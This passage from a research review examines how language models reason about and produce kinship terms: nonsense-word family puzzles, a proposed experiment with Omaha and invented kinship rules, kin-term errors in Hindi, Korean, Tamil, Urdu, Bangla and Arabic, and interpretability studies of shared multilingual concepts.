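Pashby generated 500 small families and described each one twice, once in ordinary kin vocabulary and once in nonsense words defined in the prompt. The people, the question and the right answer were the same in both versions. All 15 possible answers were English kin terms, covering grandchildren, aunts and uncles, nieces and nephews, cousins, great-aunts and great-uncles, and relatives by marriage.

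One pair concerns Julia, Ben and Eric. The ordinary version gives each person's sex, says that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings, and asks what Julia is to Eric. The answer is "aunt", because Julia is a parent's sister. The other version first defines *nuk* (x, y) as "x is a parent of y", *wug* (x, y) as "x and y are siblings" and *tor* (x, y) as "x and y are married". It then gives the facts as *nuk* (Ben, Eric) and *wug* (Julia, Ben) and asks the same question. A model has to look up two words and keep Ben and Eric in the right order, but the step from a parent's sister to "aunt" is the same.

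The first three columns are for models that answered immediately. The last two are for models that could first write up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words (%) | Nonsense words (%) | Gap (points) | Ordinary, 512 tokens (%) | Nonsense, 512 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
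| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Chance can't explain any of the four gaps between immediate answers. Gemma 4 26B, for example, solved 135 families only in ordinary words and 2 only in nonsense words.

Two of the gaps need qualifying. Almost half of Qwen3.8-27B's answers to the nonsense versions were not on the list of accepted terms. Some were kin words such as "sister" or "grandchild", which Pashby counted as wrong. When only answers on the list are counted, the model scored 82.0% with ordinary words and 57.3% with nonsense words, but these figures cover different sets of families. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest of the four when answering immediately, had most of its trouble with great-aunts and great-uncles. Without those 66 families, its gap is 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

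In one family, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent. Asked what Adam is to Iris, all four models answered "son-in-law" when the facts were given in ordinary words. With nonsense words, three answered "husband" and one "brother-in-law". Adam is Kevin's husband, so the three models probably lost track of whom the question was about. In a question about Omaha kinship, the same kind of error could be mistaken for a cultural one.

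### Room to reason and a list of answers

With 512 tokens of reasoning, the gap nearly closed in the three models that Pashby ran locally, because they improved on the nonsense versions rather than getting worse on the ordinary ones.

The size of the improvement depends on which immediate answers are used as the baseline. The table uses strict reruns for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B because about 40% of their answers in the original runs ran over several lines even with reasoning switched off, so the models may have done some working. The gaps in those original runs were 32.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 15.4 for Gemma 4 26B. Compared with the original runs, allowing 512 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on the nonsense versions by 45.0 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 16.2 for Gemma 4 26B and 13.6 for Gemma 4 31B. With only 32 tokens, all four models did worse on the nonsense versions than with none,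 perhaps because the limit cut them off halfway.

Pashby then gave two of the models a harder set of puzzles that included irrelevant facts, still with reasoning off. Without a list of permitted answers, Gemma 4 31B had a gap of 35.6 points. Listing the 15 English terms in the prompt cut this to 4.0, and asking for a code letter instead of a word cut it to 0.4. For Qwen3.8-27B, the list turned a gap of 11.6 points into a lead of 9.8 points for the nonsense versions. So a good part of the original difficulty may lie in finding the right English word rather than working out the relationship. Pardasani and Singh found a similar gap between choosing a kin term and producing one.

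Other work on family trees also finds that reasoning helps. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on finding particular relatives in a family, scoring them from 0 to 1 for naming the right people without adding wrong ones. In families of ten, DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, averaged 0.98 for aunts, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.20 and GPT-4o 0.02. In families of forty, all three scored zero for aunts, grandsons and paternal great-aunts. But the models had to answer with a 40-by-40 grid of ones and zeros, and an incomplete grid scored zero. The paper reports that R1 often ran out of tokens before it finished, so the zeros partly reflect the length of the answer.

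Pashby's pairs don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar words, because the nonsense prompts are also longer, use a bracket notation in which order matters, and sometimes list the facts in a different order. A third version could help separate these effects by writing facts as "*parent* (Ben, Eric)" and defining each word. If models did as badly on it as on *nuk* and *wug*, the notation would be the cause. Pashby also tried telling models not to translate the nonsense words into English, but they didn't follow the instruction, so it remains unclear whether they solve these puzzles by translating first.

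Unfamiliar names, at least, seem to cause models little difficulty. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, replaced the people's names in short family descriptions with random three-letter strings but kept words such as "daughter". The larger of their 11 open models inferred the unstated relationships about as well as before. The researchers also had a model read that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol, then replaced its internal record of "Beth" with that of "Eve" from another family. After the swap, the model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had apparently stored the family's structure separately from the names, an ability that reasoning in any kinship system would need.

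### What this implies for Crow and Omaha

Two of Pashby's four models lost more than 24 points on purely English kinship, so a drop of that size can occur without a cultural cause. This is a serious problem for reading KinshipQA's gap directly as evidence of culture-bound concepts.

The two drops may have different causes. In KinshipQA, the family facts are in plain English, but the rule for classifying the person at the end of the path is unfamiliar. Pashby's puzzles use the usual English classification but give the facts in nonsense words. Each nonsense word stands for a single English expression, so a model can translate the facts and then reason as usual. Omaha questions don't offer this shortcut, because no ordinary English word covers both a mother's brother and his son. Extra room to reason might therefore help less than it did with *nuk* and *wug*.

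The number of steps matters too, even in ordinary English. *Reason Popper-ly* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded, on CLUTRR's family stories. The models wrote out their reasoning and chose from 21 permitted terms.

| Steps in the chain | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| 4–5 | 78.1 | 74.2 |
| 6–7 | 68.2 | 64.9 |
| 8–10 | 59.9 | 56.9 |

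When a program checked each step against a table of kinship rules and corrected any errors, accuracy on the longest chains rose to 75.1% and 71.4%. Many of the failures therefore began with a single wrong step, such as combining two relations incorrectly or reversing one. Omaha terms require extra steps, so there are more chances to make such mistakes.

The gap between stating a rule and applying it also appears with ordinary kin terms. *Large Language Model is not a (Multilingual) Compositional Relation Reasoner* (Zhao and Zhang, 2024) found that an early ChatGPT model was better at confirming definitions, such as that a father's father is a grandfather, than at reasoning through chains of the same relations.

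### Rules that contradict what a model has learned

A kinship rule that classes a cousin as an uncle contradicts something the model has already learned, whereas *nuk* had no meaning until Pashby gave it one. Research on content effects is closer to the kinship case. A content effect occurs when the believability of a conclusion sways someone's judgement of whether it follows. Psychologists described it in people in the 1980s, and studies up to 2024 established that language models show it too. It has since become a standard target of research, and *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that lowers a system's score for showing it.

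A valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. If all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, then some dogs are cats (assuming there are any canines). *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested models on 1,280 arguments of this sort. When answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61% of those with a false one. Reasoning step by step raised that 61% to 93%.

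Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the effect as a model's average advantage when logic and believability agree. Reasoning cut this advantage from 35 points to 10 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 to 1 in Qwen3-14B. This resembles Pashby's finding, and again no foreign culture is involved. The models may well have a general method that familiar content disturbs. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content, but that these are entangled with knowledge of the world.

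Made-up rules can cause larger drops. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models fell from 74.8% and 64.2% on ordinary problems to 41.2% and 36.0% on problems with a premise that contradicted what they had learned. They tended to recite the known rule instead of applying the new one. A model does the same when it answers "cousin" to an Omaha question that includes the Omaha rule. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) calls such errors "semantic override" and notes that they can be stable. A check that only looks for inconsistency will miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

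Pashby's nonsense words have no familiar associations for a model to use, whereas a familiar word with a new meaning brings associations that no longer fit. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how much these associations interfere. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor", which made "forest" a better answer than "hospital". A matching prompt gave the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". In all 11 open models, using the word with stronger associations lowered the odds of the defined answer relative to the ordinary one, on average by a factor of between about 4 and 15, depending on the model. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, the effect was larger where the ordinary association was stronger.

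These models are small, with at most nine billion parameters, and the interference often didn't change their answers. In the "doctor" example, one model still preferred "forest" by about 3,000 to 1. But the finding matters for kinship tests in English, because they translate the Omaha term as "uncle", a word with strong associations. Omaha speakers don't face this conflict, since their word never meant only a parent's brother. Some of the models' difficulty with Crow and Omaha questions may therefore come from the translation.

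A model can also stop following a definition partway through a prompt. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-14B, instructions such as to treat "letter" as meaning "mouse", and then asked it to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and gray. Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the newly assigned word from 0% to 59%. But one intervening sentence that used "mouse" in the normal way made "mouse" the preferred answer again. Goworek and Dubossarsky didn't test kin terms. If the effect carries over, a model given a correct statement of the Omaha rule could stop applying it after a sentence that uses "cousin" in the ordinary English sense.

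### A proposed experiment

None of these studies compares a real kinship rule with an invented one. The experiment below would do so. It is a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it. It uses three sets of questions:

- **The Omaha rule under its own name.** The prompt says that the family follows the Omaha system.
- **The same rule under an invented name.** The prompt calls it, say, the Velda system.
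- **A rule that no society uses.** It has to be as complex as the Omaha rule and conflict with English just as much.

Each set would appear with and without the rule stated, and with and without room to reason, for a total of twelve conditions. The Omaha question printed in KinshipQA covers only the case where the real name is used and the rule isn't stated.

The rule that no society uses is the hardest part to design. One might simply decide that a father's brother's son is an "uncle". But if Frank's son is Anton's father's brother's son, then Anton is his father's brother's son too, and each boy would be the other's uncle. A model could stumble over that for good reason. It is safer to keep the form of the Omaha rule and replace sex with something arbitrary, such as whether a person was born on an odd or an even date:

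| | Rule | Who is an "uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Omaha | A female person's male sibling's child counts as that person's sibling. | a female parent's male sibling |
| Invented | An odd-day person's even-day sibling's child counts as that person's sibling. | an odd-day parent's even-day sibling |

If every couple has one odd-day and one even-day partner, the two rules have exactly the same structure. Suppose Felix was born on an odd date, and Frank and Frank's son were born on even ones. Under the invented rule, Frank's son counts as Felix's even-day sibling, so Anton calls him "uncle". The English answer is "cousin" and the Omaha answer is "brother", so either of these wrong answers would suggest which system the model had used. Every prompt should give each person's sex and whether their birth date is odd or even, so that all the prompts are equally long.

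When the prompt doesn't state the rule, questions about the Velda system have no right answer, and a model should respond that the system is unfamiliar. How often it answers "cousin" anyway measures its default. If it answers "cousin" just as often for the Omaha system, it is probably not using the name "Omaha".

The main comparisons are between the conditions that do state the rule:

| Result | Likely explanation |
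|---|---|
| High scores on all three sets, given room to reason | Earlier failures came from not knowing the rule or not having room to apply it. |
| Omaha rule worse under its own name than as "Velda" | Something the model has learned about the Omaha system gets in the way. |
| Omaha rule better under its own name than as "Velda" | The model is drawing on memory as well as the stated rule. |
| Omaha rule worse than the odd–even rule under both names | Learned associations with mothers, brothers and uncles interfere. |
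| Odd–even rule worse than the Omaha rule under both names | Practice with categories based on sex helps, even in an unfamiliar system. |
| Equally low scores on all three sets | The model struggles with any unfamiliar rule, or can't give up "cousin". |

The fourth result would be the best evidence for a culture-bound concept, because the two rules differ only in whether they use the distinctions that English kin terms depend on. The last result is ambiguous, since all three sets require the model to give up "cousin". Testing the model on the invented firm described earlier, whose rule has the same form but involves no relatives, would help settle it. If the model also failed that test, the problem would be unfamiliar rules in general. If it passed, the English kinship categories would be interfering with any other kinship rule, whatever its source. The concept would still be culture-bound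 in the sense used here, although the model would have no particular difficulty with Omaha culture.

Wang's results suggest repeating the questions with a neutral label, such as "term K", in place of "uncle". If a model failed only when the answer was "uncle", the English translation would be the likely cause. The stories should also avoid the word "cousin", and each question should have a single person or term as its answer. Pashby's 500 pairs gave margins of error of two to five points, so a similar number of families should detect a ten-point difference.

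Current frontier models will probably do well on all three sets if they are given the rule and can reason before answering, since much smaller models improved a lot with 512 tokens of reasoning. The immediate answers would then be more informative than the reasoned ones, as would the probability that a model still gives to "cousin" when it answers "uncle".

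## Whether models use kin terms correctly in languages that have them

KinshipQA is entirely in English, as the experiment with an invented rule would be. Speakers of Hindi or Korean choose the right word for an aunt on a wedding invitation without needing to name their kinship system, and a model writing the invitation for them has to do the same. These words are common in ordinary text, so a model has probably seen far more examples of them in training than of Omaha rules. Its mistakes with them may therefore show more directly which categories it defaults to.

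### A brother who has to be older or younger

Mongolian has a word for an elder brother and a set phrase for a younger one, but no term that simply means "brother". Linguists call this a lexical gap, where one language has no single word for a concept that another language has a word for. Japanese, Korean and Hungarian have the same gap. The sentence "My brother is three years younger than me" is therefore a good test of a translator, who has to read to the end before choosing a term for "brother".

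*Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) reports how Google Translate handled the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me" in December 2021. The Japanese, Hungarian and Mongolian versions all meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me". The Korean version made the same mistake and also implied that the speaker was male, because women use a different word for an elder brother. Only the Russian version was right, since Russian has a general word for a brother. A translator into Hungarian could have avoided the problem by using *testvér*, "sibling". Mongolian has no general word for a brother or a sibling, so a translator has to work out the brother's age from the rest of the sentence.

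English also lacks words for some kinship concepts. Javanese speakers distinguish an elder brother from an elder sister but use one word, *adhik*, for a younger sibling of either sex (*If you can distinguish, you can express*, 2025). Turkish *kardeş*, an example in *GATE X-E* (2024), means a sibling of either sex, so anyone who translates it as "brother" or "sister" has to guess. Khishigsuren and colleagues listed 198 kinship concepts and recorded 37,370 gaps in 699 languages. In the part of the data that native speakers checked, English had no word or set phrase for 154 concepts and Hindi had none for 140. The data cover the fewest languages for cousins, only 60, although a test of merging and skewing would need those records most.

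They also ran 50 English sentences containing kin terms through Google Translate. They measured each error as a number of steps through a hierarchy of concepts. Confusing "elder brother" with "younger brother" scores 2, one step up to "brother" and one step down, and a perfect translation scores 0.

| Target language | Gaps | Average error where there is a gap | Average error, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
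| Russian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Japanese | 13 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Korean | 12 | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 19 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Mongolian | 12 | 1.33 | 1.12 |

Khishigsuren and colleagues conclude that gaps are a weak point of machine translation, but this holds much better for Japanese than for Mongolian. If each gap is in a different sentence, the average error in sentences without gaps is only about 0.14 for Japanese but about 1.05 for Mongolian, almost as high as in the Mongolian sentences with gaps. Google Translate seems to have handled Mongolian kin terms badly in general.

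These results describe a translation program from 2021, and current language models may well get the sentence about the brother right. But *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) reviews later studies in which lexical gaps lowered models' scores on questions in other languages, and more so in languages less similar to English.

### Arabic and Chinese

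An Arabic speaker who mentions a cousin has to specify which side of the family the cousin is on and whether the cousin is male or female. In *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects*, Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023) gave Google Translate the sentence "his cousin gave birth to a twin". It translated "cousin" into Arabic as "father's brother's son", although the English sentence doesn't specify the side of the family and "gave birth" rules out a man.

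The right Arabic word can also depend on the region. Khalilia and colleagues collected kin terms in seven Arabic dialects and found that some dialects lack words that others have. For example, Algerians have a word for a younger brother, *maazoozi*, which has no equivalent in the Gulf dialect. Anyone testing models on Arabic kin terms would have to specify the dialect.

Mandarin raises the same difficulty as Japanese. The translators who prepared the word lists for *Multi-SimLex* (2020) had to choose between *gēge* (older) and *dìdi* (younger) for "brother". Chinese also has many more kin terms than English. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) mentions a set of Chinese kinship questions with over 500 titles, compared with 24 in the English benchmark it uses.

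Many Chinese speakers don't know all of these titles either. Language Log's *How to call your relations* (2025) describes apps that work out the correct title for a relative. A mother's younger brother's daughter, for example, is *jiù biǎojiě* if she is older than the speaker and *jiù biǎomèi* if she is younger. According to the post, younger people increasingly struggle with such terms because extended families no longer live close together. Marking a model against the complete list would therefore hold it to a standard many native speakers couldn't meet.

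No published test seems to measure how well current models translate Arabic or Chinese kin terms. Both languages have Sudanese-type terms for parents' siblings, so such a test would supply the control that KinshipQA lost by giving its Sudanese questions English answers.

### Grandmothers in Urdu stories

Urdu also divides relatives more finely than English. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 31 stories each in Urdu, set in Pakistan, and a native speaker marked the errors. A small share of the errors were passages that contradicted the story or the culture, and misused kin terms were the most common type of contradiction. In one story, DeepSeek has the characters visit the mother's side of the family but calls the grandmother there *dādī*, "father's mother", instead of *nānī*, "mother's mother". Most errors of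 this kind remained when the prompt included a few examples.

Adeeba and colleagues suggest that the models represent meaning in a form based on English. A single concept of "grandmother" would then cover both women, and the models would write whichever Urdu word is more frequent. This could explain the use of *dādī*, but it doesn't fit some of their other examples well. A wife in a DeepSeek story calls her husband *beṭā*, "son", and Qwen's characters repeatedly call elderly strangers *abbā jān*, a respectful term for a father. English speakers don't use the same word for a husband and a son, or for a stranger and a father. The models may instead have a poor grasp of who says what to whom in Urdu.

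The stories also can't show how often models make these mistakes, because the paper doesn't count the kin terms they used correctly.

### Birthday messages in Hindi, Korean and Tamil

Pardasani and Singh asked five models with downloadable weights to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations to 25 kinds of relative in Hindi, Korean and Tamil. The requests, written in English, used either a vague word such as "uncle" or the exact relation, such as "father's elder brother". Each model answered each request three times, producing 4,500 messages, 2,310 of them for an exact relation. The table gives the share of these 2,310 that contained an accepted term. The scores for each language are calculated from the paper's counts of failed messages.

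| Model | Hindi (%) | Korean (%) | Tamil (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 72.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.7 | 48.8 | 42.7 | 48.7 |
| Sarvam-M | 45.3 | 30.2 | 46.7 | 40.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.3 | 42.0 | 31.3 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 24.2 |

GPT-OSS-120B is the model mentioned earlier that did far better at choosing a term from four options than at writing it. Llama-3.3-70B had a similar gap, scoring 77.92% when choosing and 24.24% when writing. Choosing was easier than it sounds because Pardasani and Singh drew the wrong options from the whole list of terms instead of using terms for relatives close to the correct one. One question asks for the Tamil word for a father's younger brother. The three wrong options all refer to women, so someone who knew only which words refer to men could answer it. GPT-OSS-120B still answered with the word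 for a husband's sister.

Several of the low scores have little to do with kinship. Llama scored zero in Korean because it wrote all 162 messages in Latin letters, often with English notes. Kimi-K2.6 had the same problem less often in Hindi, where 47 of its 68 failed messages contained no Hindi script. When it did use the script, it got the term right about four times in five. GPT-OSS-120B always used the right script, so script can't explain the difference between its two scores.

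The scoring is also crude. A program counted a message as correct if an accepted term appeared anywhere in it. Almost a third of the correct messages (30.6%) also contained another kin term from the list, and some of these may greet the wrong relative and mention the right word only in an explanation. The program also marks messages wrong when they use only regional words or inflected forms that aren't on the list. About 27% of the failures were in the right script but contained no listed term, and these could be omissions, mistakes or correct messages. Pardasani and Singh have not yet had people check a sample of the messages.

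The models did worst on relatives by marriage. They produced an accepted term for a husband's sister's husband in only 4.44% of messages and for a younger sister's husband in 6.67%. How often people write about a particular in-law may matter more than whether English has a separate word for that relative. English speakers call both of these men brother-in-law, which might suggest interference from English, but they also use sister-in-law for both an elder brother's wife and a husband's sister, and the models scored 58.33% on the first and 18.89% on the second.

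### The mother's side of the family

When GPT-OSS-120B had to greet a maternal grandmother in Hindi, it wrote *dadiji*, the respectful word for a father's mother, the same mistake DeepSeek made in Urdu. It got the paternal grandmother right every time. To test whether this pattern was general, Pardasani and Singh compared five pairs of relatives who differ only in the sex of the linking relative. For simplicity, they call the difference a paternal advantage even for nephews and nieces, where the linking relative is a brother or sister. The table gives the score for the father's or brother's side minus the score for the mother's or sister's side, in percentage points, across all five models.

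| Pair | Hindi | Korean | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathers | +43.3 | +36.7 | +13.3 |
| Grandmothers | +50.0 | +40.0 | +23.3 |
| Parents' sisters | +26.7 | −43.3 | +16.7 |
| Nieces | +46.7 | −13.3 | +3.3 |
| Nephews | +50.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |

Tamil serves as a control. Its speakers use one word for both grandmothers and another for both grandfathers, and the answer list also gives one word for both kinds of niece and another for both kinds of nephew. Only the parents' sisters have different words. The two scores within each of the other four pairs should therefore be equal, but they differ by 10.8 points on average and by as much as 23.3. Differences of that size can evidently arise even when there are no two words to confuse. The Hindi differences are mostly far larger, so the paternal advantage there is probably real.

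In Korean, the average advantage for the father's side is only 4.0 points, and the two large positive figures are doubtful. The word for a mother's mother, *oe-halmeoni*, is the word for a father's mother with a prefix. A program that searches for *halmeoni* will also find it inside *oe-halmeoni*, so it passes a message that uses the maternal word for a paternal grandmother but fails one that makes the opposite mistake. The words for grandfathers work the same way. The nephew and niece pairs share some accepted terms, so the only clean comparison is between the parents' sisters, *gomo* and *imo*, where the models did 43.3 points better on the mother's side.

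The Hindi result also varies greatly by model. GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.0 points higher on the paternal side than on the maternal side, so it must have been right at least 90% of the time on the paternal side and at most 10% on the maternal side. The gap is 66.7 points for Llama, 43.3 for Sarvam-M, 13.3 for Kimi and 3.3 for GLM. This is also the order of their overall Hindi scores, from worst to best. The two measures overlap, since confusing the two sides lowers the overall score, but the pattern suggests that a model uses the paternal word for maternal relatives when its Hindi vocabulary is weak, and largely stops doing so as its vocabulary improves.

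Pardasani and Singh don't know what text the models learned from and don't explain why the models favor the paternal word. One plausible explanation is that *dadi* is more common than *nani* in Hindi writing, perhaps because couples have traditionally lived with the husband's parents. Word frequency could also explain the reversal in Korean if *imo* is more common than *gomo*. Anyone with a large collection of Hindi and Korean text could check these frequencies by counting the words.

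### Hindu and Muslim aunts in Bangla

A model's default can also favour one community within a country. Among Bangla speakers in Bangladesh, Muslims usually call a father's sister *fupu* and a mother's sister *khala*, while Hindus call them *pishi* and *mashi*. A model writing to a Hindu aunt therefore has to choose a word that matches both her side of the family and her religion.

BanglaSocialBench, Sijan and colleagues' set of questions about social life in Bangladesh, tests kin terms in two ways. One is a set of 345 family puzzles with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The twelve models tested scored from 31.88% (LLaMA 3 8B) to 92.46% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.98%, and none of the other models reached 70%.

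These scores may measure the ability to follow a chain of relations more than knowledge of Bangla kin categories. Of the five puzzles printed in the paper, four have answers that English also has words for ("son", "father" and, twice, "sister"). In the fifth, Arman, Belal and Rashed are brothers and the model must choose what Arman is to Rashed, but "brother" is not among the options. The writer presumably meant to ask about Rashed's son, to whom Arman is a *chacha*, or father's brother.

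GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also tested on KinshipQA, where they scored nearly the same on cultural questions about systems that merge relatives. On the Bangla puzzles, GPT-4o-mini scored 49.86% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.46%. The formats differ too much to compare the scores directly, but the much larger gap on the Bangla puzzles suggests that the two tests measure different abilities.

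Sijan and colleagues tested religious terms with separate items about how to address someone. Some items state that a person is Hindu or Muslim, some imply it with a name such as Arnab Roy, and some let the model write its own answer instead of choosing one. GPT-4o flagged answers that might use the wrong community's term, and native speakers then checked each flagged answer.

The models made between 24 and 65 such mistakes each, and eleven of the twelve made significantly more in one direction than in the other. According to the paper, the models mostly used Muslim terms for Hindus. DeepSeek V3.1 had the most lopsided split, with 51 of its 56 mistakes in one direction. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, split its mistakes 10 to 14. The different formats reuse the same questions, so the mistakes aren't fully independent. This makes a weaker imbalance, such as Qwen 2.5 72B's 38 to 21, less certain,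 but hardly affects one as large as 51 to 5.

According to the paper's text and chart, models put Muslim terms in Hindu contexts, but the caption to its table of counts defines the columns the other way round. The caption is probably wrong, because most Bangladeshis are Muslim and Sijan and colleagues suspect that the usage of minority communities is rare in training data. If the caption is right, the models prefer Hindu terms, perhaps because they learned from Bangla text written in India, where most Bangla speakers are Hindu. Neither preference could come from English, since English speakers call all four women *aunt*.

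Some of the asymmetry may come from the answer options. One printed item asks how Pranab Roy, who has a Hindu name, addresses his mother's mother. Hindus usually say *dida* or *didima*, but the only word listed for a mother's mother is *nani*, the Muslim term. A model therefore has to choose a Muslim term to get the relation right. If many items have this fault, they would bias the results in the reported direction. Answers that the models wrote without options are better evidence, because the models could use any term.

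Most of the twelve models also tended to use *apni*, the most formal of Bangla's three words for "you", where a speaker would choose a more familiar one. This default can't come from English, which has only one common word for "you". Sijan and colleagues think it may come from the Bangla text that models learn from, much of which is formal.

### How much of this English explains

We would expect a model with English concepts to lose distinctions that English lacks, such as the one between *dadi* (father's mother) and *nani* (mother's mother). But English doesn't explain why a model would use one of the two words more than the other. In these tests, models seem to default to the word that is more frequent or that the larger community uses.

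The claim that models default to Anglo-European categories therefore needs to be split in two. English may explain why a model treats two relatives as interchangeable, while local usage explains which word it then writes. The Turkish word *kardeş*, a sibling of either sex, shows that the choice of word is a general problem of translation. English is the more specific language in this case, and a translator or program still has to guess between "brother" and "sister".

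It is uncertain whether English explains even the errors that it might account for. Pardasani and Singh's requests named the exact relative, so a model that wrote *dadiji* for a mother's mother failed to use information in the request. A learner who knew no English could make the same mistake, because the two grandmothers differ in only one respect and one word is probably more familiar.

Comparing models trained on different languages could help separate these explanations. Chinese kin terms distinguish the mother's side of the family from the father's, so a model trained on a lot of Chinese might be better at keeping the two sides apart in Hindi. The two models with the smallest paternal advantage in Hindi, GLM and Kimi, come from Chinese companies. But they were also the most accurate models overall, and DeepSeek, another Chinese company's model, wrote *dādī* for a maternal grandmother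 in Urdu. A proper comparison would need models of similar ability that differ mainly in how much English and Chinese they were trained on.

None of these tests covers much of the kinship systems whose categories cut across English ones. For uncles, Hindi, Urdu and Bangla, like Arabic and Chinese, only split the English category *uncle* into narrower ones. Hindi cousin terms would be a better test, since the phrase for a father's brother's son, *chachera bhai*, contains the word for brother. But Pardasani and Singh's 25 relations include no cousins.

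Tamil comes closest, because it has a Dravidian system. A father's elder brother is *periyappa*, literally "big father", and his wife shares a term with the mother's sister. But a model can memorise *periyappa* as the Tamil for "father's elder brother" without learning the system behind it. The answer list also doesn't fully follow that system, since it gives *marumagan* for both a brother's son and a sister's son, whoever is speaking. By the usual Dravidian rules, a man calls his brother's son "son" and only his sister's son *marumagan*, while a woman does the reverse. Two native speakers approved the list, so it may reflect how some people talk now, but a model that kept the older distinction would be marked wrong.

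A short set of questions in Tamil could test whether a model understands the kinship system. A tester could tell the model that a boy's father is the speaker's *periyappa*, then ask what the speaker calls the boy. The answer is the word for an older or younger brother, depending on whether the boy is older than the speaker. Further questions could ask whether the speaker may marry the boy's sister and what the speaker calls the boy's children. A model that had only learned *periyappa* as a more specific word for "uncle" would probably get these questions wrong.

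## Whether kinship concepts are shared across languages inside a model

Hindi speakers call a father's younger brother *chacha* and a mother's brother *mama*. A model that uses both words correctly may have two concepts, or it may have a single concept of an uncle and a rule for choosing the Hindi word. Its answers could look the same in both cases, so to distinguish the two, researchers have to examine the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing the next word.

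### How researchers look for a concept

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often between 30 and 60 of them. For each word or piece of a word it holds a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers use several indirect methods:

- **Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the numbers at one layer, such as whether a relative is on the mother's side. If it works on new examples, the information is present at that layer, but the model may not be using it.
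- **The logit lens.** A model's last step turns its numbers into a word. The logit lens applies that step early, to a middle layer, to see which word the numbers are closest to at that point.
- **Sparse features.** A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the list as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Ideally each feature is active in one recognisable kind of context, such as mentions of size.
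- **Interventions.** Researchers copy numbers from one prompt into another, or add or remove a feature, and see whether the output changes. This is the best evidence that a state affects the answer.

### A shared space that leans towards English

Wendler's team applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). When one model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the final layer gave the Chinese word, but the middle layers decoded as English "flower". The team's preferred explanation was that the middle layers hold concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, though the result also looks like translation by way of English.

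Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found a larger role for English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word showed up in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B but only 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs showed this pattern more often than grammatical words. They also steered the models towards topics such as animals by adding numbers computed from sentences on the topic. Numbers from English sentences worked better than numbers from sentences in the language the model was writing in. If the concepts were fully shared, the source language should have made little difference.

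Anthropic's researchers found more sharing across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. In the full study, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, 20 of 27 such features were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in whichever language it was using. They had to amplify the new features to six times their normal strength, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of how the model normally works. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English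 word than on the French or Chinese one.

Schut and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a concept in a form shared across languages but rely on one closer to English when it writes freely. If so, the two findings are compatible, though they come from different models and tasks.

English doesn't seem necessary for a shared space. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a small model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Sharing between languages rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as it did in models trained mostly on English. Whether a model leans towards one language, and which one, probably depends on its training text. Schut and colleagues cite work on two models trained partly on Japanese, which leaned towards Japanese instead.

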